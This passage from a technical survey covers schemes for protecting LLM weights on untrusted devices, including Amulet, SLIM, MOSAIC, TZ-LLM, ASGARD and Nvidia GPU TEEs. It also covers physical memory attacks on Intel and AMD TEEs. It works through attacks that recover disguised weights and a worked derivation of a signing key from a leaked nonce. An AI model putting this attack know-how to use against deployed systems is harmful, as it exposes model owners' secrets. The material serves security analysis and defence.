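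The TEE works only at the two ends of the network. At the start, it subtracts a fresh one-time pad T from the input and sends P(X − T)Q₁ to the GPU. The GPU cancels the pad's effect after the first layer by adding a correction that the TEE prepared earlier. At the end, the TEE removes the last masks and returns only the top answer. Each pass through the network therefore takes two exchanges between the TEE and the GPU. An LLM needs one pass per token, so it would take two exchanges per token, or 2,000 for a 1,000-token answer. A layer-by-layer design with 32 blocks needs nearly 200 per token.

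### Nonlinear functions on masked values

The cancellation fails at a nonlinear function. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so applying it to a mixture of several numbers destroys information about each of them. Amulet therefore swaps the mixing mask for a shuffle before each such function, because a function that acts on each number separately gives the same result for each number in any order.

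A plain shuffle would show the GPU the true values, so Amulet first surrounds them with multiples. It uses the Kronecker product, written X ⊗ R, which replaces each number x in X with a whole block xR. If R has the rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.4), the number 3 becomes a block with the rows (1.5, 0.6) and (0.3, 1.2). For ReLU, the GPU takes four steps:

1. It expands the masked values with a random matrix R₂.
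2. It multiplies the result on both sides by helper matrices M₁ and M₂, which the TEE has prepared. These cancel P and Q and leave π₃(π₁Xπ₂ ⊗ R)π₄, where each π is a secret shuffle and R contains only positive numbers.
3. It applies ReLU. A positive multiplier passes through unchanged, since ReLU(rx) = r·ReLU(x).
4. It multiplies by the inverses of M₁ and M₂ and removes R₂, which leaves P·ReLU(X)·Q for the next layer.

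BERT and GPT-2 use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, but multiplying its input by a positive number does not generally multiply its output by the same number. For GELU, the TEE sets exactly one entry of R to 1. After the GPU applies the function, two more helper matrices, M₃ and M₄, extract the values that were multiplied by 1 and reapply the masks P and Q.

In attention, the masks on the queries and keys cancel when the GPU multiplies the two, so the GPU obtains the true attention scores with the tokens in a secret order. It can still apply softmax, which works in any order. For layer normalization, another helper matrix replaces the mask with a shuffle, a secret multiplier and a constant added to all of a token's values. Normalization then removes the multiplier and the constant.

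### A proof of zero leakage, and the mask inside M₄

Mao and colleagues claim that everything the device owner sees has zero mutual information with the weights, so even an owner with unlimited computing power would learn nothing about the weights beyond what the model's answers reveal. This is the strongest claim made for any weight obfuscation scheme covered so far, and it rests on a proof in three parts, for the input, the linear layers and the nonlinear layers.

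The disguised matrix alone nearly supports this claim. Any private matrix of the same rank could have produced it with some choice of masks, so comparing its columns with a public checkpoint, as ArrowMatch does, doesn't help an attacker. But the device owner also sees the helper matrices. The proof includes M₁ to M₄ in what the attacker observes, and its argument is that they reveal nothing about the values X. It doesn't cover what they reveal about the mask Q, which also protects the weights.

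The published formula for M₄ is

M₄ = π₄ᵀE₂π₂ᵀQ

The two shuffles and the selection matrix E₂ only reorder the rows of Q and insert rows of zeros between them. Anyone who deletes the rows of zeros has all the rows of Q in an unknown order.

In the example, M₄ could have the rows (0, 0), (1, 2), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The attacker keeps (1, 2) and (1, 1), which are the rows of Q₂ in reverse order, and multiplies the disguised matrix by the inverse of the matrix they form. The result has the rows (−0.9, 0.9) and (1.9, −0.8) and is still disguised by Q₁. If the previous layer also ended in a GELU, its M₄ contains the rows of Q₁. Removing Q₁ gives a matrix with the rows (0.1, 1) and (1, 0.1), which is the private matrix with its columns swapped.

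The attacker can leave the swap in place. Using the same recovered rows on the next layer puts that layer's inputs in the same order, and a network gives the same answers when its internal values are renumbered consistently. This attack needs no public checkpoint or training.

ReLU networks have a similar weakness. Each column of M₂ is the Kronecker product of a column of Q⁻¹ and a column of positive random numbers. Taking entries at regular intervals gives the column of Q⁻¹ times a positive number, and positive multipliers pass through ReLU unchanged. The helper matrix for layer normalization is a simpler form of the mask in ArrowCloak. It contains the columns of the inverse mask in shuffled order, all multiplied by one secret number and then added to one shared vector.

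The helper matrices don't reveal the outer masks of the first and last layers. But the attacker could probably solve for the first layer from known inputs, and could retrain the last layer on the model's outputs, as in the attack on DarkneTZ.

Attention scores separately leak information about the weights. In the first block, the scores equal XW_qW_kᵀXᵀ up to a fixed scale, where W_q and W_k are the matrices that produce the queries and keys. A device owner who knows X and sees enough scores can solve for the product W_qW_kᵀ. Keeping the token order secret does little to prevent this in a text generator, where each token may draw only on earlier ones. If the GPU enforces this rule on the shuffled scores, the number of permitted entries in each row reveals the token's position.

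These attacks follow from the published formulas, but no published experiment appears to have confirmed them, and an implementation could differ from the formulas. Mao and colleagues answered ArrowMatch with their proof and plots showing that the disguised weights have different statistics from the originals, but they did not run an attack with a public checkpoint. Neither the ArrowRevelio nor the Collapse experiments included Amulet. Fresh randomness would not remove the weakness, because Amulet already draws new shuffles for each run and every new M₄ contains the same rows of Q. Computing the nonlinear functions in the TEE would remove it, but the TEE and GPU would then have to exchange data after every few layers.

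### Amulet's speed, accuracy and storage

Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on a laptop with an Intel Core i7-10870H processor, which supports SGX, and an Nvidia RTX 2070 Super GPU. The models ranged from AlexNet to GPT2-XL. Running a model with Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as running it unprotected on the GPU, and about 2.9 times as long for GPT-2 models of every size. Amulet was eight to nine times faster than running the whole model in the enclave, but this comparison covers only image networks because the transformers did not fit in the enclave. TEESlice and TSQP took 1.5 to 3 times as long as Amulet.

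The protected models chose the same top answer as the originals in every test. Rounding errors build up in larger models and reached 0.017 in GPT2-XL's outputs, but an extra normalization step at the end reduced them to less than a millionth.

The helper matrices increased the size of ResNet-18 from 43 to 56 MB and ResNet-152 from 223 to 677 MB. This data sits in ordinary memory, so the TEE's small size is not an obstacle.

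Preparation could be a bigger problem for an LLM generating text. For the smallest GPT-2, disguising the model was a one-time step that took 4.5 seconds, and preparing fresh random material took another 0.72 seconds per run. If every generated token needs new material, a 1,000-token answer would require 12 minutes of preparation. The tests did not measure this because they used GPT-2 to classify film reviews, which takes only one run per review.

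### SLIM mixes columns with reflections

*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, ICML 2026) also lets transformed values pass through consecutive disguised layers before they return to the TEE. It is designed to protect the weights of LLMs on untrusted devices. Its disguise, called T-Way Mixing, combines columns within blocks and shuffles them, in successive rounds.

The mixing uses Householder matrices. Such a matrix reflects a vector x in a mirror whose position depends on a secret vector v:

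xH = x − 2(x·v)v / (v·v)

Reflecting twice brings back the original, so H is its own inverse. For v = (1, 2), H has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). Applied to the private columns (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), it produces

0.6·(1, 0.1) − 0.8·(0.1, 1) = (0.52, −0.74)

−0.8·(1, 0.1) − 0.6·(0.1, 1) = (−0.86, −0.68)

For the input (2, 3), the GPU returns −1.18 and −3.76. Applying H to these two numbers gives the correct outputs, 2.3 and 3.2.

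Reflections can mix large groups of columns with little work in the TEE. Reflecting a block of b numbers takes about 2b multiplications, half to compute x·v and half to scale v, so the work per number doesn't grow with the block. GroupCover, by contrast, needs 512 multiplications per output for a group of 512 columns. Repeating the mixing and shuffling spreads each private column further. With blocks of eight, two rounds can combine up to 64 columns and three rounds up to 512.

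If values pass between layers without a correction, each layer's weights must undo the transformation that the previous layer left on its output, as in Amulet. Reflections are compatible with two of the steps between linear layers in an LLM, normalization and attention. They preserve a vector's length, so they don't interfere with the common form of normalization that divides a token's values by their root mean square, provided the layer's learned multipliers are moved into the next matrix. In attention, they cancel if queries and keys are multiplied by the same reflection H, because (QH)(KH)ᵀ = QKᵀ. Functions such as GELU do not generally preserve reflections, so a design has to handle them in the TEE or by some other method.

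Wang, Guan and colleagues report that SLIM runs up to 13.80 times as fast as earlier obfuscation schemes and preserves the model's outputs. The comparison is with other protected systems, so it does not show how much slower SLIM is than an unprotected GPU. Based on their evaluations, they describe SLIM's security guarantees as robust.

The structure that makes reflections easy to undo could also help an attacker who has the public checkpoint. In the example, the public columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the disguised columns are a rough estimate of the mixing matrix, with rows (0.52, −0.86) and (−0.74, −0.68). This estimate is not quite a reflection, because fine-tuning has changed the columns slightly. But the attacker knows that the true mixing matrix is a reflection, and the reflection closest to the estimate has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). This is exactly H, so applying it to the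 disguised columns recovers the private ones.

The match is exact because the example is symmetrical. In a real layer it would be approximate, and several rounds, or a second transformation on the rows, would make the search much harder. The attacker still has far more data than unknowns. For a width of 4,096, one round of reflections and shuffling has 4,096 secret numbers and one secret order, while the attacker can compare against almost 17 million weights in the public checkpoint. A mixing matrix without such a pattern would resist this attack, because the attacker could not tell the mixing from the changes made by fine-tuning and would recover only the public weights.

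Refreshing the key could make the attack easier if the disguise mixes only the columns. Two versions of an invertible matrix W would then be WM₁ and WM₂, where M₁ and M₂ are the secret mixing matrices. Multiplying the inverse of the first version by the second cancels the private weights and gives M₁⁻¹M₂, an exact equation relating the two secret matrices. Zhou and colleagues did not test Collapse on SLIM.

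### MOSAIC adds noise to a low-rank mask

Chiang and colleagues published MOSAIC (Masked Outsourcing of Secure AI Computations) in July 2026. It targets data centres, not user devices. A trusted GPU, for example one with its own TEE, passes the linear operations to untrusted GPUs in the same machine and handles the rest itself. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a competing system, says MOSAIC hides both the weights and the user's input from the untrusted GPUs.

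Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson (2026), in *Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication*, describe the disguise as a combination of low-rank factors and additional noise. In its simplest form, applied only to the weights, such a mask looks like this:

W_obf = W + UV + E (modulo a prime)

UV is a low-rank mask of rank r, and E contains small random errors. The untrusted GPU computes

X·W_obf = XW + (XU)V + XE

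The trusted side subtracts (XU)V, as with any low-rank mask, and the last term stays in the result as a small error.

Let W be the matrix from the Slalom example, with rows (1, 4) and (2, 1), and let the input X be (2, 3), with all arithmetic modulo 97. Let U be the column (10, 20), V the row (30, 5), and E the noise matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). The GPU receives W + UV + E, which has rows (11, 54) and (20, 3), multiplies X by it, and returns (82, 20). The trusted side computes XU = 80 and (XU)V = (72, 12), then subtracts (72, 12) from the GPU's result to get (10, 8). The correct answer is XW = (8, 11), so the errors are 2 and −3. A practical system first multiplies the weights by a large factor so that the noise affects only the last digits.

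The mask UV + E has the same form as AS + E in Learning with Errors (LWE). If LWE is hard, nobody can tell the mask from a completely random matrix. The trusted side can remove it with far less work than a full matrix product. ArrowCloak also invoked LWE, but it treated the changes made by fine-tuning as the errors, whereas MOSAIC generates its own noise.

Both the noise and the modular arithmetic are necessary. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* cites a result by Bootle and colleagues that LWE without the modular step is usually easy to solve by least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data. Without noise, a low-rank mask has the weakness that ArrowRevelio exploits.

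Cohen and colleagues measure how much a purely low-rank mask can hide. If every entry of a secret matrix is a random 0 or 1, a rank-10 mask keeps an attacker's chance of guessing any given entry below 50.05%, even with unlimited computing power. But the bound on the attacker's advantage over random guessing doubles for every two bits the attacker already knows about the matrices. After 20 bits it guarantees nothing, and a public checkpoint supplies far more than that. They also prove that an attacker who sees the disguised matrix can rule out every candidate whose difference from it has a rank greater than the mask's. If prior knowledge leaves only one plausible candidate among the rest, the attacker has found the secret.

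MOSAIC's security argument assumes that LWE and a related problem, Learning Parity with Noise (LPN), are hard to solve. In LPN, most of the equations are exactly right and a few are wrong by an arbitrary amount. This assumption is a stronger basis for security than resistance to a list of known attacks. If it holds and the masks are large enough, subtracting the public checkpoint from W_obf does not help an attacker, because the private changes remain under a mask that looks random. Comparing two versions with independently refreshed masks does not help either, because their difference also looks random. The argument covers an observer who follows the protocol. MOSAIC does not check the untrusted GPUs' results, so it cannot detect false ones.

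### MOSAIC on a 72-billion-weight model

Merbaum and colleagues ran MOSAIC's own code with Qwen2.5-72B, using Nvidia H200 data-centre GPUs connected by a fast direct link. They compared it with Maverick, which hides the input and checks the results but gives the untrusted GPU the plain weights. The ranges cover prompts of about 1,000 to 7,000 tokens.

| | MOSAIC | Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1 trusted, 3 untrusted | 1 trusted, 1 untrusted |
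| Prompt tokens processed per second | 211–261 | 645–1,010 |
| Tokens generated per second | 1.83–1.84 | 18.4–21.6 |
| Trusted GPU's time per generated token | 43 ms | 19–27 ms |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Checks the results | No | Yes |

The comparison favours Maverick because its figures exclude mask preparation, while MOSAIC's include it. Most of the gap in generation speed comes from the untrusted GPUs, which took 479 milliseconds per token in MOSAIC and 22 in Maverick. Merbaum and colleagues did not time an unprotected GPU or a trusted GPU running the whole model, so their results do not show how much MOSAIC gains by offloading.

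The noise seems to do little harm in short tasks. A note on the news site of the security firm zkSecurity reports that MOSAIC matches ordinary 16-bit inference on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, with models of about 70 billion weights. A reader objected in a comment there that a single benchmark gives little evidence about long outputs, where small errors have more time to build up.

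In both systems, data must cross between the trusted and untrusted sides several times in each block. Maverick needs four rounds per block after grouping the matrices that share an input, or 257 rounds per token for Qwen3-32B, which has 64 blocks. Merbaum and colleagues consider this practical only over a very fast connection.

Slalom needs a fresh pad for every token, a problem that Maverick's method of generating pads might seem to solve. The trusted side multiplies a public matrix G by a vector e that is almost entirely zeros. If learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard, the result looks random. For a width of 4,096, G has 32,768 columns and e has 157 non-zero entries. Once the product of the weight matrix W and G is available, the correction for a new pad combines 157 columns of WG, which takes about a twenty-sixth of the work of multiplying W by the pad directly. Merbaum and colleagues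 show that an earlier shortcut of this kind, *Slalom at the Carnival*, can leak information about the input.

This method does not work for secret weights on a phone. Anyone who has WG and the public matrix G can solve for W, so the TEE would have to keep WG secret, and WG takes up more than 500 MB for one matrix of width 4,096.

MOSAIC hides the weights, but it would be hard to fit on a user's device. Its masked version of the 72-billion-weight model takes about 290 GB, or four bytes per weight, twice the usual size. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights would need 32 GB. The trusted side also does a substantial share of the work, which takes 43 milliseconds per token on one of the fastest GPUs available. A phone or laptop would have to do this work in a TEE on its main processor, unless its GPU could be trusted.

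## TZ-LLM and ASGARD, which protect the accelerator too

Attackers have repeatedly undone weight obfuscation. The alternative is to extend the TEE's protection to the accelerator while it runs the model. The weights then stay encrypted in storage and are readable only in protected memory, so an attacker has no obfuscated matrices to compare with a public checkpoint.

On phones, the accelerator is often a neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the main chip designed for matrix products. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) runs a whole LLM in TrustZone's secure world and gives it temporary access to the NPU for each heavy computation.

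### TZ-LLM: loading the weights while the model runs

A phone with at most 24 GB of memory cannot permanently reserve 8 GB for one model. The secure world's memory therefore has to grow when the user asks a question and shrink afterwards, which is slow if the steps run one after another. For Llama-3-8B at 8 bits per weight, Wang, Shi and colleagues measured 2.3 seconds to start the program, 4.2 to obtain secure memory, 4.1 to read the weights from storage and 0.9 to decrypt them. Including some smaller steps, the user waited 11.6 seconds before the model began to work. The main processor then took 165 seconds to process a 512-token prompt. The NPU is 12.5 times faster at this stage, so it would take about 13 seconds.

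Obtaining the memory takes so long because TrustZone's memory controller can protect only eight regions, each of which must be contiguous in physical memory. The normal operating system scatters its data across memory, so it first has to move any data out of the region to be protected.

TZ-LLM hides most of the delay by preparing later layers while earlier ones compute. A conventional LLM always uses its weights in the same order, so the program knows what it will need next. For each group of weights, it takes these steps:

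1. The secure world asks the normal operating system for the memory directly after its current region, and checks that the address it receives really is adjacent.
2. The normal system reads the encrypted weights from storage into this memory. The device owner can still access it, but finds only encrypted data.
3. The secure world extends its protected region over the new memory, which shuts the normal world out.
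4. The secure world decrypts the weights there. It also verifies them with a checksum, in case the normal system supplied false data.
5. The NPU and the main processor compute with these weights while the earlier steps continue for later layers.

Averaged over the model's 32 blocks, the measured times are about 0.29 seconds per block for obtaining memory, reading and decrypting, and about 0.41 seconds per block for the NPU's computation with a 512-token prompt. The next block is therefore ready before the NPU finishes the current one, so in the ideal case preparation adds a delay of roughly 0.29 seconds instead of 9. With a 32-token prompt, the computation takes about a sixteenth as long, so the NPU has to wait for storage.

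The steps also compete for the main processor, which moves memory, decrypts weights and does part of the model's computation. TZ-LLM gives priority to computation that is ready to run, then to preparing the missing weights needed soonest. It splits preparation into small pieces so that more urgent work can interrupt it.

After the answer, the secure world erases and releases memory as the phone's other apps need it, starting from the end of the region. This keeps the region in one piece and leaves the earliest layers in memory, so the next answer can start immediately. The method suits mixture-of-experts models less well, because TZ-LLM loads all of their weights even though they use only some for each token.

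### TZ-LLM: lending the NPU to the secure world

Other apps need the NPU, for example to recognize objects in photos, so TZ-LLM cannot assign it to the secure world permanently. A full second driver would add an estimated 60,000 lines of code to the TEE, and restarting the driver at each switch would take 32 milliseconds.

TZ-LLM instead divides the driver's work. The normal driver continues to manage power and the queue of jobs. A secure driver of about 1,000 lines only runs the model's own jobs:

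1. For each secure job, the secure driver puts an empty placeholder in the normal driver's queue.
2. When the placeholder's turn comes, the normal driver hands over the NPU.
3. The secure driver blocks the normal world's access to the NPU's control registers and redirects the NPU's signals to the secure world.
4. It waits for any normal job that is still running to finish.
5. It allows the NPU to read secure memory, then starts the real job.
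6. When the job ends, it withdraws this access and returns the NPU.

Any normal job must finish before the NPU gets access to secure memory, because otherwise that job could copy the weights out. The device owner controls the queue, so the secure driver also numbers its jobs and refuses to run one twice or out of order.

The device owner can still see how much memory each group of weights takes and how long each NPU job runs. According to Wang, Shi and colleagues, this may reveal the model's structure but not the values of its weights.

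### Speed on a Rockchip board

The tests used an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a development board with a Rockchip RK3588 chip, 16 GB of memory and a modest NPU. The four models, from smallest to largest, were TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights), Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3 and Llama-3-8B, all stored at 8 bits per weight. The table shows the time to first token on three sets of typical phone tasks and, from a separate test, the speed of generating later tokens.

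| Compared with | Time to first token | Generation speed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model in TrustZone, without the NPU or overlapping steps | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% faster |
| Unprotected model, loaded from storage for each answer | 5.2–28.3% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |

The NPU barely speeds up generation because producing one token at a time gives it too little parallel work. The protection also has little effect on generation speed, since the weights are already in secure memory by then.

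Compared with a stricter baseline, an unprotected model that stays in memory, TZ-LLM took 8.1% to 21.2% longer to produce the first token on two of the task sets. On the third, a set of short chat prompts, the overhead was 2.5 to 3.7 times because loading took longer than computing. Keeping part of the model in memory reduces this wait but leaves less memory for other apps. Wang, Shi and colleagues deliberately filled the board's memory for these tests, so a phone with free memory should do better.

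*FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later design, avoids the search for unbroken memory. It adds a small hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system and controls which memory pages the system can reach. The hypervisor can withdraw individual pages from anywhere in memory, so on a board with much of its memory in use, obtaining 8 GB took 0.57 seconds instead of 6.44. The first token arrived 1.85 times sooner on average than in a TrustZone version that also used the NPU and overlapped steps but needed unbroken memory. Generation was 3% slower than without protection.

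Wang, Shi and colleagues rejected page-by-page protection because its extra address lookups slowed other apps by 2% on average and up to 9.8%, even when the LLM was idle. FlexServe turns the lookups off when no protected task has run for a while. It also adds about 4,500 lines of trusted code.

### ASGARD: a protected virtual machine with its own NPU

TZ-LLM needs a new NPU driver for the secure world and changes to the secure operating system, which usually belongs to the phone maker. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025) does not change TrustZone's software. It runs the model in a protected virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in software, which contains an ordinary Linux system and the manufacturer's unmodified NPU driver.

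The isolation comes from pKVM, a hypervisor that Google developed for Android. It keeps Android out of a protected virtual machine's memory, but normally leaves all other hardware, including the NPU, to Android. ASGARD extends it in three ways:

- **Control registers.** Software operates the NPU by writing to certain memory addresses. While the virtual machine holds the NPU, the hypervisor makes these addresses available only to that machine.
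- **Memory access.** The NPU reads memory directly, through a unit called an IOMMU that decides which addresses each device may reach. The hypervisor controls every IOMMU on the chip, so the NPU can read the virtual machine's memory but no other device can.
- **Reset.** When the NPU changes hands, the hypervisor clears it so that the next user finds no leftover weights.

Android can take the NPU back at any time, but the hypervisor first erases the memory it is returning and disconnects the NPU from the model.

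The virtual machine starts only if the model owner has signed its contents and the device is locked to the manufacturer's software, so someone who unlocks the phone to install a modified system cannot start it. The owner can verify the machine through attestation before sending the weights. The machine then stores an encrypted copy of the model for later use.

The model owner must trust the hypervisor, the software in TrustZone, the chip and everything inside the virtual machine. ASGARD adds about 2,200 lines of code to the hypervisor's original 12,000. It also shrinks the virtual machine from 28 to 17.4 MB by removing parts of Linux that the model does not need. The virtual machine still contains a kernel and the proprietary NPU software, and a flaw in either could expose the weights. ASGARD's threat model excludes side channels and physical tampering.

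ASGARD's protection added 2.01% to the time MobileNetV1, a small image classifier, took per image. The test board used the RK3588S, which is closely related to the chip in the TZ-LLM tests. A simulated version of ShadowNet took 4.3 times as long as ASGARD. Even without obfuscation, the partitioned version was 1.43 times slower than ASGARD because it repeatedly switched between the TEE and the NPU.

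ASGARD's remaining overhead comes mainly from interruptions. When the NPU meets an operation it does not support, it signals the main processor, and the signal has to pass through Android before it reaches the virtual machine. Moon and colleagues therefore reorder independent operations so that the main processor can handle several unsupported ones together:

| Model | Exits to Android, before and after reordering | Added time, before and after reordering |
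|---|---|---|
| SSD-MobileNetV1 (object detection) | 13, 2 | 3.47%, −1.36% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 (object detection) | 18, 10 | 2.11%, 0.85% |
| Lite Transformer encoder | 26, 16 | 15.16%, 6.07% |
| Lite Transformer decoder | 38, 20 | 33.88%, 3.26% |

These models are tiny, and the virtual machine had only 512 MB of memory. The text generator ran for a single step. An LLM would repeat the interruptions for every token, but each step would also take longer, so the relative overhead should be smaller. These tests don't show how well ASGARD would handle several gigabytes of weights on a busy phone, which is the problem much of TZ-LLM's design addresses.

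### AgenTEE and Arm's newer architecture

ASGARD relies on a hypervisor to isolate its virtual machines. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), an extension for its newer Armv9 processors, enforces isolation in hardware. CCA's protected virtual machines, called realms, can use as much memory as the device has free and support remote attestation. A manager of about 27,000 lines of code checks what the ordinary hypervisor does to realms, so the hypervisor, which has about 300,000 lines, does not have to be trusted.

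*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses realms to protect an LLM agent, a program that lets a model plan tasks and call other software. The model, the agent's code and outside applications may belong to companies that do not trust one another, so each runs in its own realm. Each company attests its realm before sending its secrets, and the realms exchange data through memory that the normal system cannot read.

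AgenTEE added at most 5.14% to the time per query compared with ordinary processes, in tests with GPT2-Medium and a compressed Llama-3.2-1B. A typical chatbot query to the Llama model took 290 seconds with AgenTEE and 278 without it. These results are weak evidence of the overhead on a future phone, because Abdollahi and colleagues found no CCA hardware on sale and used a prototype of the architecture on a Radxa Rock 5B board. They also ran the models without an accelerator. A planned extension to CCA will let realms use GPUs and NPUs.

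### Nvidia GPUs with their own TEE

Companies can already buy data-centre accelerators with built-in protection. Nvidia's GPU TEEs work with a TEE on the main processor, usually a confidential virtual machine whose memory the server's operator cannot read. The GPU starts in a protected mode and proves its identity by attestation. The two TEEs then encrypt the commands and data they exchange over the PCIe bus. Existing GPU programs run unchanged.

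*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) measured the overhead on an H100, a GPU from Nvidia's Hopper generation. Llama2 7B produced 4.4% to 7.5% fewer tokens per second with protection on, and the loss shrank with longer inputs and more simultaneous requests. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs, but the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

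*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a performance overhead of 1% to 3% with well-configured software. Asad and Grunseid, who both work at Confidential.ai, compared the same B200 GPUs on the same machine with protection on and off. They did not test the security of the hardware.

The overhead was far higher with standard software: Qwen3-8B lost 34% to 39% of its speed on one GPU. Normally, the main processor collects each new token while the GPU works on the next one, but protected mode made the GPU wait for the transfer. A software change restored this overlap and brought the loss for another model, Qwen2.5-72B, to under 1% with 1 to 32 simultaneous requests.

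The encrypted command channel can also slow the GPU down. Each command took about 12 microseconds longer to send, and one common program sent about 185 commands per generation step. This added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.51 milliseconds. Recording the commands once and sending them as a single batch removes most of the delay. With several GPUs, some delay remains because the GPUs must encrypt the data they exchange. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and 3% on eight.

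Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* lists the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Server Edition for protected workloads. Nvidia also advertises confidential computing for its Vera Rubin NVL72, which extends the protection across a rack of 72 GPUs. All of these are server products. The DGX Spark, a small Blackwell desktop computer, lacks the feature, according to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*.

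GPU TEEs therefore do not help with a model on a phone or laptop, but they suit a company that installs its model on a customer's servers. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* gives two examples. Deepgram and Fortanix protect a speech model's weights on customers' premises, and Dell and SpaceXAI use Blackwell GPUs to secure AI models there.

Some of these customers may not need a GPU. Recent Intel server processors have matrix instructions that make LLMs much faster. Chrapek and colleagues ran all of Llama2 7B inside SGX on one of these processors. Throughput was only 4.8% to 6.2% lower than without SGX, and each token took less than 200 milliseconds. For small workloads, running the model in TDX, Intel's TEE for whole virtual machines, was cheaper than renting a protected H100.

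### Which user devices offer a usable TEE

Intel removed SGX from its Core consumer processors starting with the 11th generation, and now offers it only on Xeon server processors. The machines used to time ArrowCloak and Amulet had eighth- and tenth-generation Core processors. A company can't use SGX or an Nvidia GPU TEE to protect a model on a customer's new Intel laptop.

Phones are better placed in theory because TrustZone is widespread, but its secure world runs only programs that the device maker has approved. In FlexServe, the program that runs the LLM is signed with the device vendor's private key. Abdollahi and colleagues list limited access for outside developers among the drawbacks of existing TEEs on user devices. A phone maker could use TrustZone for its own models, but an independent model owner would need a phone maker to install the program. Samsung's tool for app developers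 opens part of the secure world to others, but it manages keys for encrypted models and does not make TrustZone a general platform for LLMs.

Android's protected virtual machines are more open in principle, because ASGARD lets the model owner sign the virtual machine, so the phone maker would not have to approve each model. But the phone maker would still have to ship ASGARD's modified hypervisor and adapt it to each chip. On Google's Pixel 6, for example, the accelerator can only be reset through software in TrustZone.

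| Device | TEE | Protected accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Current Android phone | TrustZone, plus protected virtual machines on some models | Research prototypes only |
| Future phone with Arm CCA | Realms | Planned |
| New Intel consumer PC | No SGX | None from Nvidia |
| Server on a customer's premises | SGX or confidential virtual machines | Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell server GPUs |

### Protected accelerators compared with partitions

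Partitions work with an ordinary GPU and its existing driver, but they still need a TEE that the model owner can program. The loss of SGX on new consumer PCs therefore affects SGX-based partitions as much as any other design, and a partition in TrustZone needs the phone maker's cooperation just as TZ-LLM does. Protecting the accelerator also requires the maker to change how the device shares its NPU.

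Partitions also need less trusted code, because the GPU driver and the software that runs the heavy layers stay outside the TEE. TZ-LLM's trusted code includes llama.cpp, which runs the model, and the small NPU driver, while ASGARD's includes a whole Linux system. More trusted code means more places for an exploitable bug, and one bug could expose every weight in readable form.

But a similar bug would also defeat a partition, because an attacker who steals the TEE's keys can decode the obfuscated matrices on the GPU. Obfuscation adds a second risk, that someone finds a better way to analyze the obfuscated weights. A manufacturer can fix a bug before anyone exploits it on most devices, but if the obfuscation is weak, an attacker can record the matrices today and decode them years later. TEESlice avoids this second risk, but only for models whose large matrices are already public.

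The TrustZone designs are vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the device. TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so TZ-LLM leaves the whole model unencrypted in the phone's memory chips while it runs. *Tessera* (2026) proposes decrypting weights directly into the NPU's on-chip memory, so that unencrypted weights never reach main memory.

The evidence on speed favours protected accelerators, though the only direct comparison is ASGARD's, against a simulated ShadowNet on a small image model. Wang, Shi and colleagues did not time a partition on their board, but TZ-LLM lost less than 5% of its generation speed on models of up to 8 billion weights, while the partitions' timings come mostly from smaller models and include much larger slowdowns. Protected accelerators lose less speed because they work on the true values, so the TEE does not have to hide activations or correct results between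 layers.

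## Physical attacks on trusted hardware

Weight obfuscation and protected accelerators both work only if the device owner cannot read the TEE. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that broke this assumption for the TEEs in current Intel and AMD servers. Each attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot that can observe or alter the signals between the processor and the memory.

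### How encrypted memory can reveal a key

A TEE's data leaves the chip whenever the processor writes it to main memory. Server processors encrypt the data first, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. Someone watching the memory bus can't decrypt the ciphertext but can see when a value recurs at an address. If only a few values are possible there, the observer can work out which ciphertext stands for which value.

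Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used such a dictionary against the Intel program that vouches for a machine's attestations. For every signature, the program draws a new secret number k. It processes k a few bits at a time, and for each group of bits it fetches an entry from a small table. An observer who recognizes the entries learns k, which is enough to find the private key d, because the signature contains a number s with

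s = (h + rd) / k (modulo a prime)

Here h is the hash of the signed message and r is the other number in the signature, so the attacker knows both. The private key is d = (sk − h) / r. For example, working modulo 97, suppose h = 10, r = 20 and s = 69, and the attacker has learned that k = 3. Then sk − h = 197 = 3, so d = 3/20 = 5, since 20·5 = 100 = 3. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signing operation.

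Battering RAM uses an interposer that changes the address signals so that two addresses lead to the same memory location. The attacker then reaches protected data through the address the processor does not guard, without needing a dictionary.

Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that the older SGX on consumer processors resisted these attacks because it encrypted data differently on every write. Intel gave up this property on servers to protect much more memory. The desktop enclaves used to time ArrowCloak were therefore better protected against a memory tap than the server enclaves Intel still sells.

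### Three attacks and the manufacturers' responses

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik LLC |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| TEEs affected | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the attacker obtains | Read and write access to SGX memory | SGX attestation key | Intel attestation key; signing keys from a program in an AMD virtual machine |
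| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |

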